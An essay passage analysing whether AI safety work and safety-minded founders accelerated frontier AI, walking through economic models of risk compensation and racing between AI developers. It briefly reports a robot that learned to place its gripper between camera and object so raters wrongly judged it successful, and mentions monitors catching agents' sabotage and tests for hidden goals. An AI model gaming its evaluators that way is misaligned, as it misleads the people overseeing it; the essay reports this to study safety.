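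In recent years, 80,000 Hours has advised readers to judge these jobs role by role. It considers safety and security roles a strong option for some people, and is much more wary of roles that mainly advance capabilities. In its older advice on replaceability, it recommends asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. You would have much more impact on a safety team that would otherwise leave the post empty than on one with ten good applicants waiting. If a capabilities team would leave the post empty, that is a reason not to join, since you would advance capabilities more than if someone else would have taken the job.

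### Did concern about AI risk help to start the leading companies?

The most serious charge against bringing people into AI safety is that early warnings about powerful AI, made before most of these programmes existed, persuaded talented and wealthy people to build it themselves.

Some links between concern about AI risk and DeepMind are well documented. Shane Legg, a co-founder, said in a 2011 interview that he considered AI the century's biggest risk. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis reached Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference run by the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, who now funds much of the work on AI safety, was also an early investor.

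OpenAI's founders were reacting partly to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email became public in a later lawsuit between them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence its approach to safety.

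Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

In 2023 Altman wrote on social media that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's writing also brought people into safety research. In the survey that Bergal describes, 11% of respondents named it as one of their four main influences.

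These records show that concern about risk influenced some of the people who founded and funded the companies. They don't show that this concern made powerful AI arrive earlier or made the world more dangerous. Both claims depend on inferring what would have happened without that concern.

The usual reply is that these companies, or close equivalents, would have appeared anyway. Google started a small deep learning project in 2011, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in 2013. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Commercial and scientific interest is enough to explain all of this. With so much talent and money entering the field, somebody would eventually have tried training very large models.

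Even if another company would eventually have done what OpenAI did, it might have taken several years longer. OpenAI invested heavily in larger language models before most of its competitors did, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 led Google to hurry its own products. Suppose another company was equally likely to have done the same things at the same time or two years later. Then OpenAI's founding brought powerful AI forward by one year on average. That year may matter a great deal if people would have used it to prepare.

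The argument that Anthropic caused the race is weaker, because OpenAI and DeepMind were already well established when it was founded. Its effect depends more on whether an additional competitor makes everyone hurry and whether rivals copy a more careful company.

Anyone who blames the safety movement for these companies also has to credit it for the benefits they brought. If Google alone had led the field, progress might have been slower, but safety teams might also have been smaller, and fewer people in government might have taken the risk seriously. Defenders of the movement think people would then have faced the same dangers later and less prepared. Critics think the extra time would have been worth more than the preparation, much of which has gone into keeping up with systems the companies themselves built.

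The answer matters less for someone choosing a career in 2026 than it did in 2010, when an introduction to one investor could make a real difference to whether an ambitious AI company got started. The leading companies now spend billions of dollars on computing and have been recruiting for years. A training programme that sends a few graduates into capabilities work today adds them to a very large workforce, while those it sends into safety join a field of roughly a thousand researchers.

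## Does safer technology lead a developer to take more risk?

Even when safety work doesn't displace anyone or replace anyone's spending, a developer may respond to it by building something more dangerous. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single AI developer with no rivals and finds that safety work can make a catastrophe more likely, even if the developer understands the risk perfectly and would much rather avoid it.

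### A model with one developer

Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer, which does none of its own, then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or ruins its future) or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe is

survival = e^(−*C*/*S*)

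where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain at *C* = 0 and becomes less likely as *C* rises. Only the ratio of *C* to *S* matters, so if outsiders double *S* and the developer doubles *C*, the risk stays the same.

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each extra unit of *C* adds one unit of value by definition. The constant *k* is the value of life without AI on the same scale. If *k* is positive, the people at the company would rather live without AI than have it cause a catastrophe. The developer chooses *C* to get the highest

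expected payoff = e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S* per unit. The developer keeps going until the two are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. Therefore, when *S* is greater than *k*,

*C* = *S* − *k*

survival = e^(−1 + *k*/*S*)

When *S* is smaller than *k*, even a little capability costs too much in risk, and the developer stays at *C* = 0. With *k* = 1, the results are:

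| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |

With still more safety work, survival keeps falling towards 37%.

If *S* rose from 2 to 4 and the developer stayed at *C* = 1, survival would rise from 61% to 78%, a direct gain of about 17 percentage points. But the developer triples its capability, and survival drops to 47%. The offset rate is about 178%.

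### Why cheaper capability can mean less survival

In this model, the developer accepts a lower chance of survival to gain capability, and safety work reduces how much survival chance it gives up for a given gain. At *S* = 2, a developer that accepts a 61% chance of survival gets one unit of capability. At *S* = 4, it gets two units at the same 61%.

Trammell compares this to a government that pays for better carrot farming. Carrots become cheaper, so shoppers will probably buy more of them. They might spend some of the savings on extra potatoes, or they might buy fewer potatoes because carrots are now the cheaper way to fill up. A government that wanted people to eat more potatoes would therefore be unwise to subsidise carrots. In this comparison, the potatoes represent survival.

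How the developer responds depends on *k*. If *k* = 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. The developer then doubles *C* whenever *S* doubles, so the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does, and the offset rate is exactly 100%.

If *k* = 1, the developer more than doubles *C* when *S* rises from 2 to 4. It wants to double the total value of survival, *C* + *k*, from 2 to 4. Safety work doesn't change *k*, the value of life without AI, so the whole increase has to come from *C*, which goes from 1 to 3.

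A negative *k* means the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. With *k* = −1, it chooses *C* = 3 when *S* is 2, and *C* = 5 when *S* is 4. The chance of survival rises from 22% to 29%, an offset rate of about 75%. Safety work helps here, but only because the developer was already taking an enormous risk.

Trammell thinks a positive *k* is more typical. One commenter objected that some useful AI poses no threat of existential catastrophe, whereas any *C* above zero is risky in the formula. Trammell replied that *C* = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. *k* is then the value of life with that system, and a positive *k* is even more plausible because a developer with good, safe products has more to lose.

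How much safety work encourages risk-taking also depends on which systems it protects. Suppose *k* = 1 and the developer can release either a modest system (*C* = 1) or a powerful one (*C* = 3). At *S* = 2, the chance of survival is 61% with the modest system and 22% with the powerful one, and the developer prefers the modest one. If outsiders raise *S* to 4, the chances become 78% and 47%, and the developer switches to the powerful system, so survival falls from 61% to 47%. If outsiders instead find a method that protects only the modest system, raising its chance of survival to 78%, the developer stays with that system and survival rises.

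This is why Trammell suggests improving the safety of medium-capability systems that developers were going to deploy anyway. He also gives a reason to do the opposite, which is that developers and others already work on the safety of systems close to release, so extra work on those is more likely to crowd out someone else's.

### What if there is a limit to useful capability?

The developer has so far been able to gain without limit from more capability. In reality, more capable systems cost more to build and run, and at some point a developer would stop even if safety were no concern at all. Suppose it reaches that point at *C* = 3. With *k* = 1, it hits the limit when *S* is 4, and after that it has no use for cheaper capability:

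| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Survival therefore follows a U shape. Early safety work makes risky systems attractive enough to build, and later work makes those systems safer. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Recovery can take a lot of safety work. Survival gets back to 61% at *S* = 6 but doesn't reach 99% until *S* is about 300.

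The limit is on the system's value to the developer, so a technically impressive system may be close to it. A company that gains little from being twice as profitable reaches its limit sooner than one that wants to transform the world. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the amount of existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth is extremely sensitive to how risk-averse they are.

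Trammell uses heroin as an example of a case with a lot of room for risk compensation, because people use it far less than they would if it were harmless. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its dangers put people off using it. He expects that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does now.

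The sharp corner at *S* = 4 is artificial. As a developer nears its limit, each further unit of value requires a larger increase in capability, and so probably a larger increase in risk. Trammell concludes that a developer would stay slightly below its limit and respond a little to any safety improvement.

The left side of the U also depends on the survival formula. Trammell says his results carry over to another formula, survival = *S*/(*S* + *C*), but they only partly do. With that formula and *k* = 1, the developer wants as much capability as it can get as soon as *S* passes 1. If the limit is 3, it jumps from *C* = 0 to *C* = 3, and survival drops from 100% to about 25%. After that, more safety work always raises survival, to 40% at *S* = 2 and 57% at *S* = 4. Going from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4 therefore reduces risk under this formula but not under the original one, and there is no data to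 choose between them.

A law can set a lower limit than the developer would choose. If a regulator caps *C* at 1, the exponential formula gives 61% survival at *S* = 2, 78% at *S* = 4 and 88% at *S* = 8. Safety work that would have backfired without the law now has its full direct effect.

### Higher risk and lower welfare

In the first example, the developer's expected payoff rose while the chance of survival fell. A higher payoff is always available to a developer that judges the risk correctly, because after a safety improvement it could keep its old system and have a better chance of survival. If it chooses something riskier instead, it must expect to gain even more.

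Whether other people gain from safer technology depends on whether they would make the same trade between risk and profit as the developer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. The valley exists because the developer gets much of the profit while other people bear much of the risk. Even a selfish developer would hold back a system more dangerous than those in the valley, while a sufficiently safer system would be safe enough for everyone.

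To put numbers on the valley, suppose the public gets the same benefit from capability as the developer but values life without AI at 3 instead of 1. The developer still chooses *C* using its own *k* of 1, with a limit of 3:

| Safety work (*S*) | Survival | Developer's expected payoff | Public's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 47% | 1.89 | 2.83 |
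| 8 | 69% | 2.75 | 4.12 |

The public is worse off than at the start until *S* reaches about 4.3. It is worst off at *S* = 2, even though the chance of survival is lowest at *S* = 4, because by *S* = 4 the extra capability has made up for some of the extra danger. At *S* = 8, the public is better off than it was with no risk. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe would still prefer *S* = 1.

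Guest and colleagues point out that a developer can enter the valley before it releases anything, because a capable enough system may be dangerous during training. Regulators can also push society into the valley if a partial improvement persuades them to approve a system they would otherwise have blocked. The paper's remedies mostly change who decides whether a system is deployed. A licensing body could refuse deployments that are too risky for society, and better security around a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) would stop a reckless group from stealing and deploying it.

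### When the developer misjudges the risk

If the developer thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1 and no limit on capability, a well-informed developer would take no risk at *S* = 1, but this one chooses *C* = 1 and has a 37% chance of survival. That chance falls to 22% at *S* = 2 and 17% at *S* = 4.

The overconfident developer is much more dangerous at each of these levels of safety work, but its mistake doesn't change the direction of the effect, and more safety work still reduces survival when *k* is positive. However, the mistake means safety work can leave the developer worse off by its own standards. At *S* = 0.5 it takes no risk and has a payoff of 1. At *S* = 1 it expects a payoff of 1.21 from its new system, but the true figure is 0.74.

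A developer's mistake about how much the *latest* safety work achieved can determine whether that work raises or lowers survival. Take *k* = 0, where accurate beliefs give an offset rate of exactly 100%, and suppose outsiders double *S* from 1 to 2. If the developer thinks *S* has quadrupled, it raises *C* from 1 to 4 and survival falls from 37% to 14%. If it thinks *S* has risen only to 1.5, survival rises to 47%.

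Safety work therefore does the most damage when it looks better than it is. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was being trained to grasp objects and learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the people rating it thought it had succeeded. A method can also work well on today's systems but fail on more capable ones, giving developers and governments a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, clear statements about whether a method will still work on stronger systems, and releasing models in a way that lets the developer withdraw them later.

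Trammell therefore concludes that donors should prefer work whose benefits developers underrate. But, as he acknowledges, a developer has to know about a safety method to use it, and is unlikely to adopt one that it thinks is useless. It may be easier to correct overconfidence directly, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities and showing the developer the results.

### Do developers want something different, or believe something different?

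The example with the public assumed that people disagree about how much risk is worth taking. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that this is the main disagreement in AI. The commenter argued that safety researchers and people running AI companies value combinations of safety and capability very similarly, and disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. Many safety researchers also hope for huge benefits from AI, and even someone who cares mostly about the distant future might accept some risk because AI could help prevent other catastrophes.

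Trammell thought preferences matter more than that. If he knew that one person cared mainly about great outcomes for people alive today and another about all future generations, he would expect to do better than chance at guessing which of them worked on capabilities. But he agreed that different beliefs could well be the bigger reason for disagreement. He added that in the model, these different beliefs change little if one side's estimate of the risk is simply a fixed multiple of the other's, but change a lot if the two sides disagree about how much further safety work helps.

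Outsiders could use better evidence to persuade a developer that underestimates the danger. If a developer understands the danger and accepts it, better evidence would not change its behavior, so outsiders need a law or some other way to make the company bear more of the consequences.

The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back much for safety reasons also said that, if they started to, the main danger would be the one developer that thinks the risk is low and presses ahead. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it could be valuable even if a pure safety improvement would backfire.

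Trammell largely accepted this. He edited his introduction to say that it wasn't obvious to him whether risk compensation is a big deal for AI. But he guessed that restraint would become more common once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and serious dangers. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the restraint he expected in 2024.

The model also includes only one decision, after which the catastrophe either happens immediately or never happens. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead models development over time and assumes that safety knowledge lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. If so, safety work that leads a developer to take a risk this year might still protect people from more powerful systems later.

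### How to tell whether a developer is near its limit

The most useful question is what the developer would do if someone solved all its safety problems. If it would release much the same systems on much the same dates, it is already releasing nearly all it can, and safety work should have close to its full direct effect. If it would immediately release something far more valuable, extra risk-taking could offset much of that effect.

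Outsiders can't directly observe how much a company is holding back because of safety concerns, but they can look for finished models it hasn't released, or valuable features it has switched off for most customers. The evidence is stronger if the company has named the safety test that a model failed and releases the model soon after it passes. A company that launches with known safety problems unresolved is probably already releasing close to as much as it can. The same is probably true of a company whose release dates depend on when it can get enough chips or when training finishes.

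The size of the sacrifice matters as well. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra in under two months, so that decision may have cost it only a couple of months' sales of one upgrade. A company that gave up a whole line of products for years would be much further from its limit. Stated reasons can mislead, since a company may blame safety for a delay caused by a shortage of computing power, or say nothing about a dangerous project it quietly dropped. Internal release plans from before and after a safety improvement would be better evidence, especially if they showed which problem the company was waiting to fix.

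## What happens in a race when safety becomes cheaper or better?

A developer without rivals can use a safety improvement to make its system safer without losing anything. In a race, a rival might use the same improvement to build a more powerful system and win the market. Researchers have built several models of this problem, with different results. In some, better safety technology has no benefit until it is very good. In others, it provides most of the benefit that a simple estimate would predict. In one, it can either end a race or start one, depending on the kind of safety work.

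### Why a breakthrough can leave everyone as unsafe as before

Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, poses a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems follow human values and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which lets readers change the model's numbers. In the model, a company can get higher performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets a company build a higher-performing system at the old level of risk, which makes it more likely to beat its rivals. If all the companies do this, the whole benefit can go into performance.

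A small invented race between two companies shows how. Each company chooses its system's performance, and its chance of winning is its share of the two companies' total. The winner gets a prize worth 1. A disaster destroys the prize and also costs each company ½. With *A* standing for the quality of safety technology,

survival = e^(−total performance/*A*)

expected payoff = survival × chance of winning − (1 − survival) × ½

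When *A* is 4, both companies choose a performance of 1, and neither can do better by changing. The chance of survival is 61%. Suppose researchers double *A* to 8. If both companies stayed at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 78%. But each could then gain by raising its performance, and they stop only when both have reached 2. The chance of survival is then back at 61%, so the offset rate is 100%.

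The companies don't gain from this either. Each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.11, the same as before the breakthrough. If both had stayed at 1, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.28. The single developer in the previous section could always gain from a safety improvement because it valued capability for its own sake, whereas a company here values capability only because it helps to beat the other company.

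Making companies lose more in a disaster would improve the chance of survival where better technology doesn't. If each company lost 1 instead of ½, perhaps because courts made them pay for the damage, the chance of survival would be 72% at any value of *A*.

As in the one-developer model, safety technology starts to help once companies reach a level of performance too expensive to exceed, which Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. Companies that don't care about safety may be there already. With a boundary of 2, the invented race gives these results:

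| Safety technology (*A*) | Performance of careful companies | Their survival | Performance of companies that ignore the risk | Their survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 61% | 2 | 37% |
| 8 | 2 | 61% | 2 | 61% |
| 16 | 2 | 78% | 2 | 78% |

The first doubling helps the reckless companies a great deal but doesn't help the careful ones. The second has its full direct effect on both groups. A safety researcher who saw no benefit from the first doubling would therefore be wrong to give up.

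Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety improvement could encourage researchers to develop new technology that pushes the boundary outwards, and companies would then offset some of the safety benefit. But it thinks safety research is very unlikely to leave the world at greater risk. In the model, that happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins.

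### When computing power becomes cheaper

A government that wants safer AI might try to make safety research cheaper by subsidising the computing power it uses. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a model where each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is again its share of total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

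odds = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

The exponent *α* measures how quickly safety improves with more computing power, and *β* measures the same for performance. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high *θ* means a high *safety tax*, which is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system safe.

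If the companies are identical, cheaper computing power reduces the risk of disaster only when *θ* is less than *α*/*β*. For example, if *α* and *β* are both ½, the cutoff is 1. Suppose a company has 9-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster, and cheaper computing power leads it to double its spending on both safety and performance. If *θ* is ½, the odds improve to about 10.7 to 1. If *θ* is 2, they fall to about 6.4 to 1, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes.

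A donor who gives a company computing time for safety research may face the same problem, because the company might respond by cutting its own safety spending.

A small subsidy to a single company can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one brings the chance of disaster close to zero. Once rivals can barely compete, the subsidised company no longer needs to put everything into performance and can put a great deal into safety. This depends on the prize having a fixed size. A company that also wanted powerful AI for its own sake would keep pushing performance after its rivals fell behind.

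Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful company often backfires when it is only somewhat more careful than its rival. If it is careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, helping it is reliably better than helping the rival only when the two companies' beliefs about this are very far apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful company. Helping the careful company makes its rival cut corners to keep up. Subsidising the rival instead relieves that pressure, and the careful company still won't sacrifice much safety to compete.

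These findings come from solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters, mostly with two companies. Jensen and colleagues describe them as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs.

### When safety knowledge builds up over time

The models so far leave out time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan lets companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge accumulates. Three companies each take an AI project through a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research during this period. Gan sets safety research's share at 5%, and the rest serves customers.

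The *hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In words, the formula for each project is

hazard = (danger of having the current system + danger of advancing × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety knowledge grows by about 0.086 a month, so a year of research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. A company that slows down reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it is also exposed for longer to the danger of the system it already has.

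A catastrophe in any project destroys what all three companies hope to gain. Each company's payoff is

payoff = survival × discount for delay × (value without the prize + prize × chance of winning)

The prize is commercial leadership, and Gan sets its value at three times what a company has without it. A head start improves a company's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A company that finishes one year ahead of two rivals that tie wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

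When every company spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. At that point, finishing a month later would raise a company's expected payoff by roughly 2.75% through a better chance of survival. It would lower the payoff by 2.5% through a worse chance of winning and by 0.25% through delay. The gain and the loss are equal, so no company wants to change its speed. (A month's delay makes everyone safer, but the company that delays counts only its own benefit.)

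Now let safety research become more productive, so that each month adds more knowledge. A month of delay then removes a larger fraction of the remaining danger, but there is less danger left to remove. Starting from Gan's baseline, the second effect is stronger. Delay is no longer worth what it costs in lost chances of winning, and the companies speed up:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies stay at 50% capability research | Share they choose | Risk at that share | Offset rate |
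|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% | – |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

With safety research 1.25 times as productive, risk would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody reacted, but faster development in response brings it back up to 66%. Across the higher productivities in the table, the reaction cancels 26–34% of the gain. This share is lower at 2 times than at 1.5 times because the companies have reached the limit of what they can put into capability research, which is 95% when 5% goes to safety.

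In the row for 0.75 times, safety research is so unproductive that waiting achieves little, so the companies race as fast as they can and the risk is 89%. Gan's figures imply that raising productivity to the baseline would cut this to about 81% if they kept racing at that speed. But higher productivity also makes waiting worthwhile, so they slow down and the risk falls to 75%. The offset rate for this improvement is about −84%. Raising productivity can therefore make companies slow down when safety research is poor and speed up once it is better.

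Even without rivalry, companies that agreed on one speed for everyone would use a safety improvement partly to go faster. With an improvement to 1.25 times the baseline, the best common share of capability research rises from 0.06% to 0.22%, while risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Gan also looks at a rule that forces companies to do more safety research by using 25% of their computing power for it. All of them put the remaining 75% into capability research, and risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. Gan's equations imply that risk would have fallen to about 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%, so the offset rate is about 26%, close to the figure for more productive research.

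The rule leaves no computing power for customers, which no real company could accept for long. The companies in the model lose nothing by this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoff. A company that needed the revenue would have less computing power to move into the race, so the offset might be smaller. Gan also fixes how much safety research the companies do, so his offsets don't include any crowding out of that research.

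Gan makes clear that the percentages are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reduce the risk to 40%, another judgment from the same example. He then set how strongly the prize depends on speed so that companies would settle on 50% capability research.

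Other inputs could change the offsets a lot. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10%. If the risk in his model were below about 12%, companies would go beyond 50% capability research even without a prize for arriving early, so they would have less room to speed up in response to safer technology. They would also have less room if the dangerous period lasted a year or less, because they would already be at 95% capability research. I'd take the 26–34% as an example of a moderate offset, not as an estimate for today's AI companies.

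### Moving the safe limit or reducing the danger beyond it

In Gan's model, safety knowledge makes every system less dangerous but never completely safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead assume a safe limit below which systems carry no risk of disaster. This limit rises steadily as safety research progresses. Two companies each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop. If either goes beyond the limit, both face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end both companies' profits.

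The companies might race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means advancing only as fast as the safe limit rises. Fudenberg and Koh work out when each of these is an *equilibrium*, a pattern that neither company can gain by abandoning. The answer is simplest if the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the limit. Let *g* be the speed of the safe limit as a fraction of the companies' full speed. A company's own development at full speed raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's lowers it at a rate *β*, which is smaller. Starting with both companies at the limit:

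- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing can last.
- If it is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or pacing can last.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last and permanent racing can't.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both companies get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is better for both. The upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up by keeping to the safe limit while its rival races. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a company would slow down for a while even if its rival didn't.

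As an invented example, let *α* be 30% a year and *β* 20%. The safe limit rises at half the companies' full speed, and the hazard beyond it is 12% a year. Then consider two kinds of safety work:

| | Speed of the safe limit (*g*) | Hazard beyond it | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 12% | 5% | 15% | Racing or pacing |
| The limit rises faster | 0.7 | 12% | 3% | 9% | Pacing |
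| The danger beyond it falls | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 15% | Racing |

When the safe limit rises faster, pacing becomes more attractive because a company that keeps to the limit gives up less growth. Companies then develop faster, but they stay within the limit, where there is no danger.

Making it less dangerous to cross the limit gives companies more reason to cross it. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on what they were doing before. If they were already racing, the chance of a disaster over ten years falls from 70% to 33%, and their reaction offsets none of that gain because they can't go any faster. If they were pacing, the chance rises from zero to 33%, and the safety work has no direct benefit because there was no risk to reduce.

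Some real projects may fit this distinction. A reliable test for hidden goals could move the limit by letting companies build more capable agents that they know to be safe. A monitor that catches half of an agent's attempts at sabotage would make the agent less dangerous, but not safe. In practice, many projects would do some of both. Nobody knows exactly where a safe limit lies, or whether there is one, whereas the model assumes that companies always know.

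A single breakthrough can also matter a lot if the companies are already past the limit. If they are only slightly past it, they may both pause until safety catches up, but if they are far past it, the pause would last so long that they prefer to keep racing. A breakthrough that brings the limit closer to them can make the pause short enough to be worthwhile.

Still, faster safety research doesn't always end a race. If the hazard is zero at the limit and grows steadily with distance from it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies. Each company keeps racing because it expects the other to. When racing and not racing can both last, the model doesn't determine which one will occur.

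Companies may also be unable to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a company that can develop a system internally for some time before its rival learns of it. A longer delay lets the company build a bigger lead by secretly breaking away, and for moderate hazards pacing becomes impossible once the delay is too long. Outside evaluators can therefore also reduce risk by revealing internal progress sooner, which can make it easier for companies to hold back even if it doesn't make any system safer.

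Greater danger can also encourage racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a decision about when to invest in a risky project, and finds that higher catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which companies race. This is because coming first offers at least a slim chance of survival, while coming second means near-certain doom. In that case, safety work that reduces the danger should make racing less likely, which would add to its direct benefit.

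The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about what a company can achieve by slowing down. In their model, companies can avoid the danger if they hold back together. But a company has little reason to hold back if it expects its rival to press ahead regardless and fears the rival's victory as much as a disaster.

### How many companies there are and how much they have

Safety work can also change a race by saving companies money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company in this race divides its limited resources between speed and safety. If a fixed total is spread over more companies, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

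Giving each company more resources also always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, each company expects to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives. Above that number, the companies expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, and extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

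Companies may keep racing towards something they expect to harm them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The invented race from earlier in this section works the same way. With two companies, each had an expected payoff of 0.11. If a third joins, the chance of survival falls from 61% to 45%, and each company expects to lose 0.13. But a company that dropped out while the other two carried on would expect to lose 0.21, because it would still suffer from a disaster and could no longer win the prize.

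When outside safety research saves every company money, the effect is similar to giving them all more resources. By this reasoning, the savings would add to the research's benefit when there are few companies and reduce it when there are many. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. Nobody has worked out whether today's AI industry is above or below the number of companies at which the effect reverses. That number depends on how companies value the prize and the danger.

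Gan also finds that more companies make the race more dangerous, although he gives each newcomer its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed total:

| Number of companies | Share of capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When another company joins the race, each company has one more rival to take the prize from. Each company's project also accounts for a smaller share of the total danger, so the company has less reason to slow down. This second effect comes from Gan's assumption that, at a given speed, the total danger is the same however many projects there are. If each new project adds its own danger instead, companies may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one company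 to five.

The number of companies could also affect the offset rate. Two companies at 11% have plenty of room to speed up after a safety improvement, while four or five companies at 95% have none, so safety work is less likely to lose its benefit in the more dangerous race.

A new entrant can be less reckless than its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris explains that it could lead private companies to be more careful. This gives some support to founding a company to make the race safer, but only if the company stays cautious once it has investors and rivals of its own.

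*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing companies may deploy too early to get ahead, or wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's experience. Safety research might end this waiting by letting a company find out in advance whether its system works safely. The paper also finds that a rush to deploy is more likely when companies' technologies are closely related. A safety method that every company adopts could therefore make a rush more likely if it makes their systems more alike.

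### Assumptions and results

These models are all theoretical, and their results can differ even when the companies in them have similar goals. The table shows the effect on total risk after companies react.

| Model | What companies choose | What changes | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | How much risk to accept for higher performance | Every level of performance becomes safer | Can stay the same until companies reach the performance boundary, then falls |
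| Jensen and colleagues | How much computing power to buy, and how to divide it between safety and performance | Computing power becomes cheaper for everyone | Falls if the safety tax is low, rises if it is high |
| Gan | How much computing power to spend on capability research | Safety research becomes 1.25 to 2 times as productive | Falls, with 26–34% of the gain lost |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | The safe limit rises faster | Falls if companies switch from racing to pacing |
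| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | The danger beyond the limit falls | Falls if companies were already racing, rises if they switch from pacing to racing |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | When to invest and deploy | Catastrophic risk falls | Falls, and companies race under fewer conditions |
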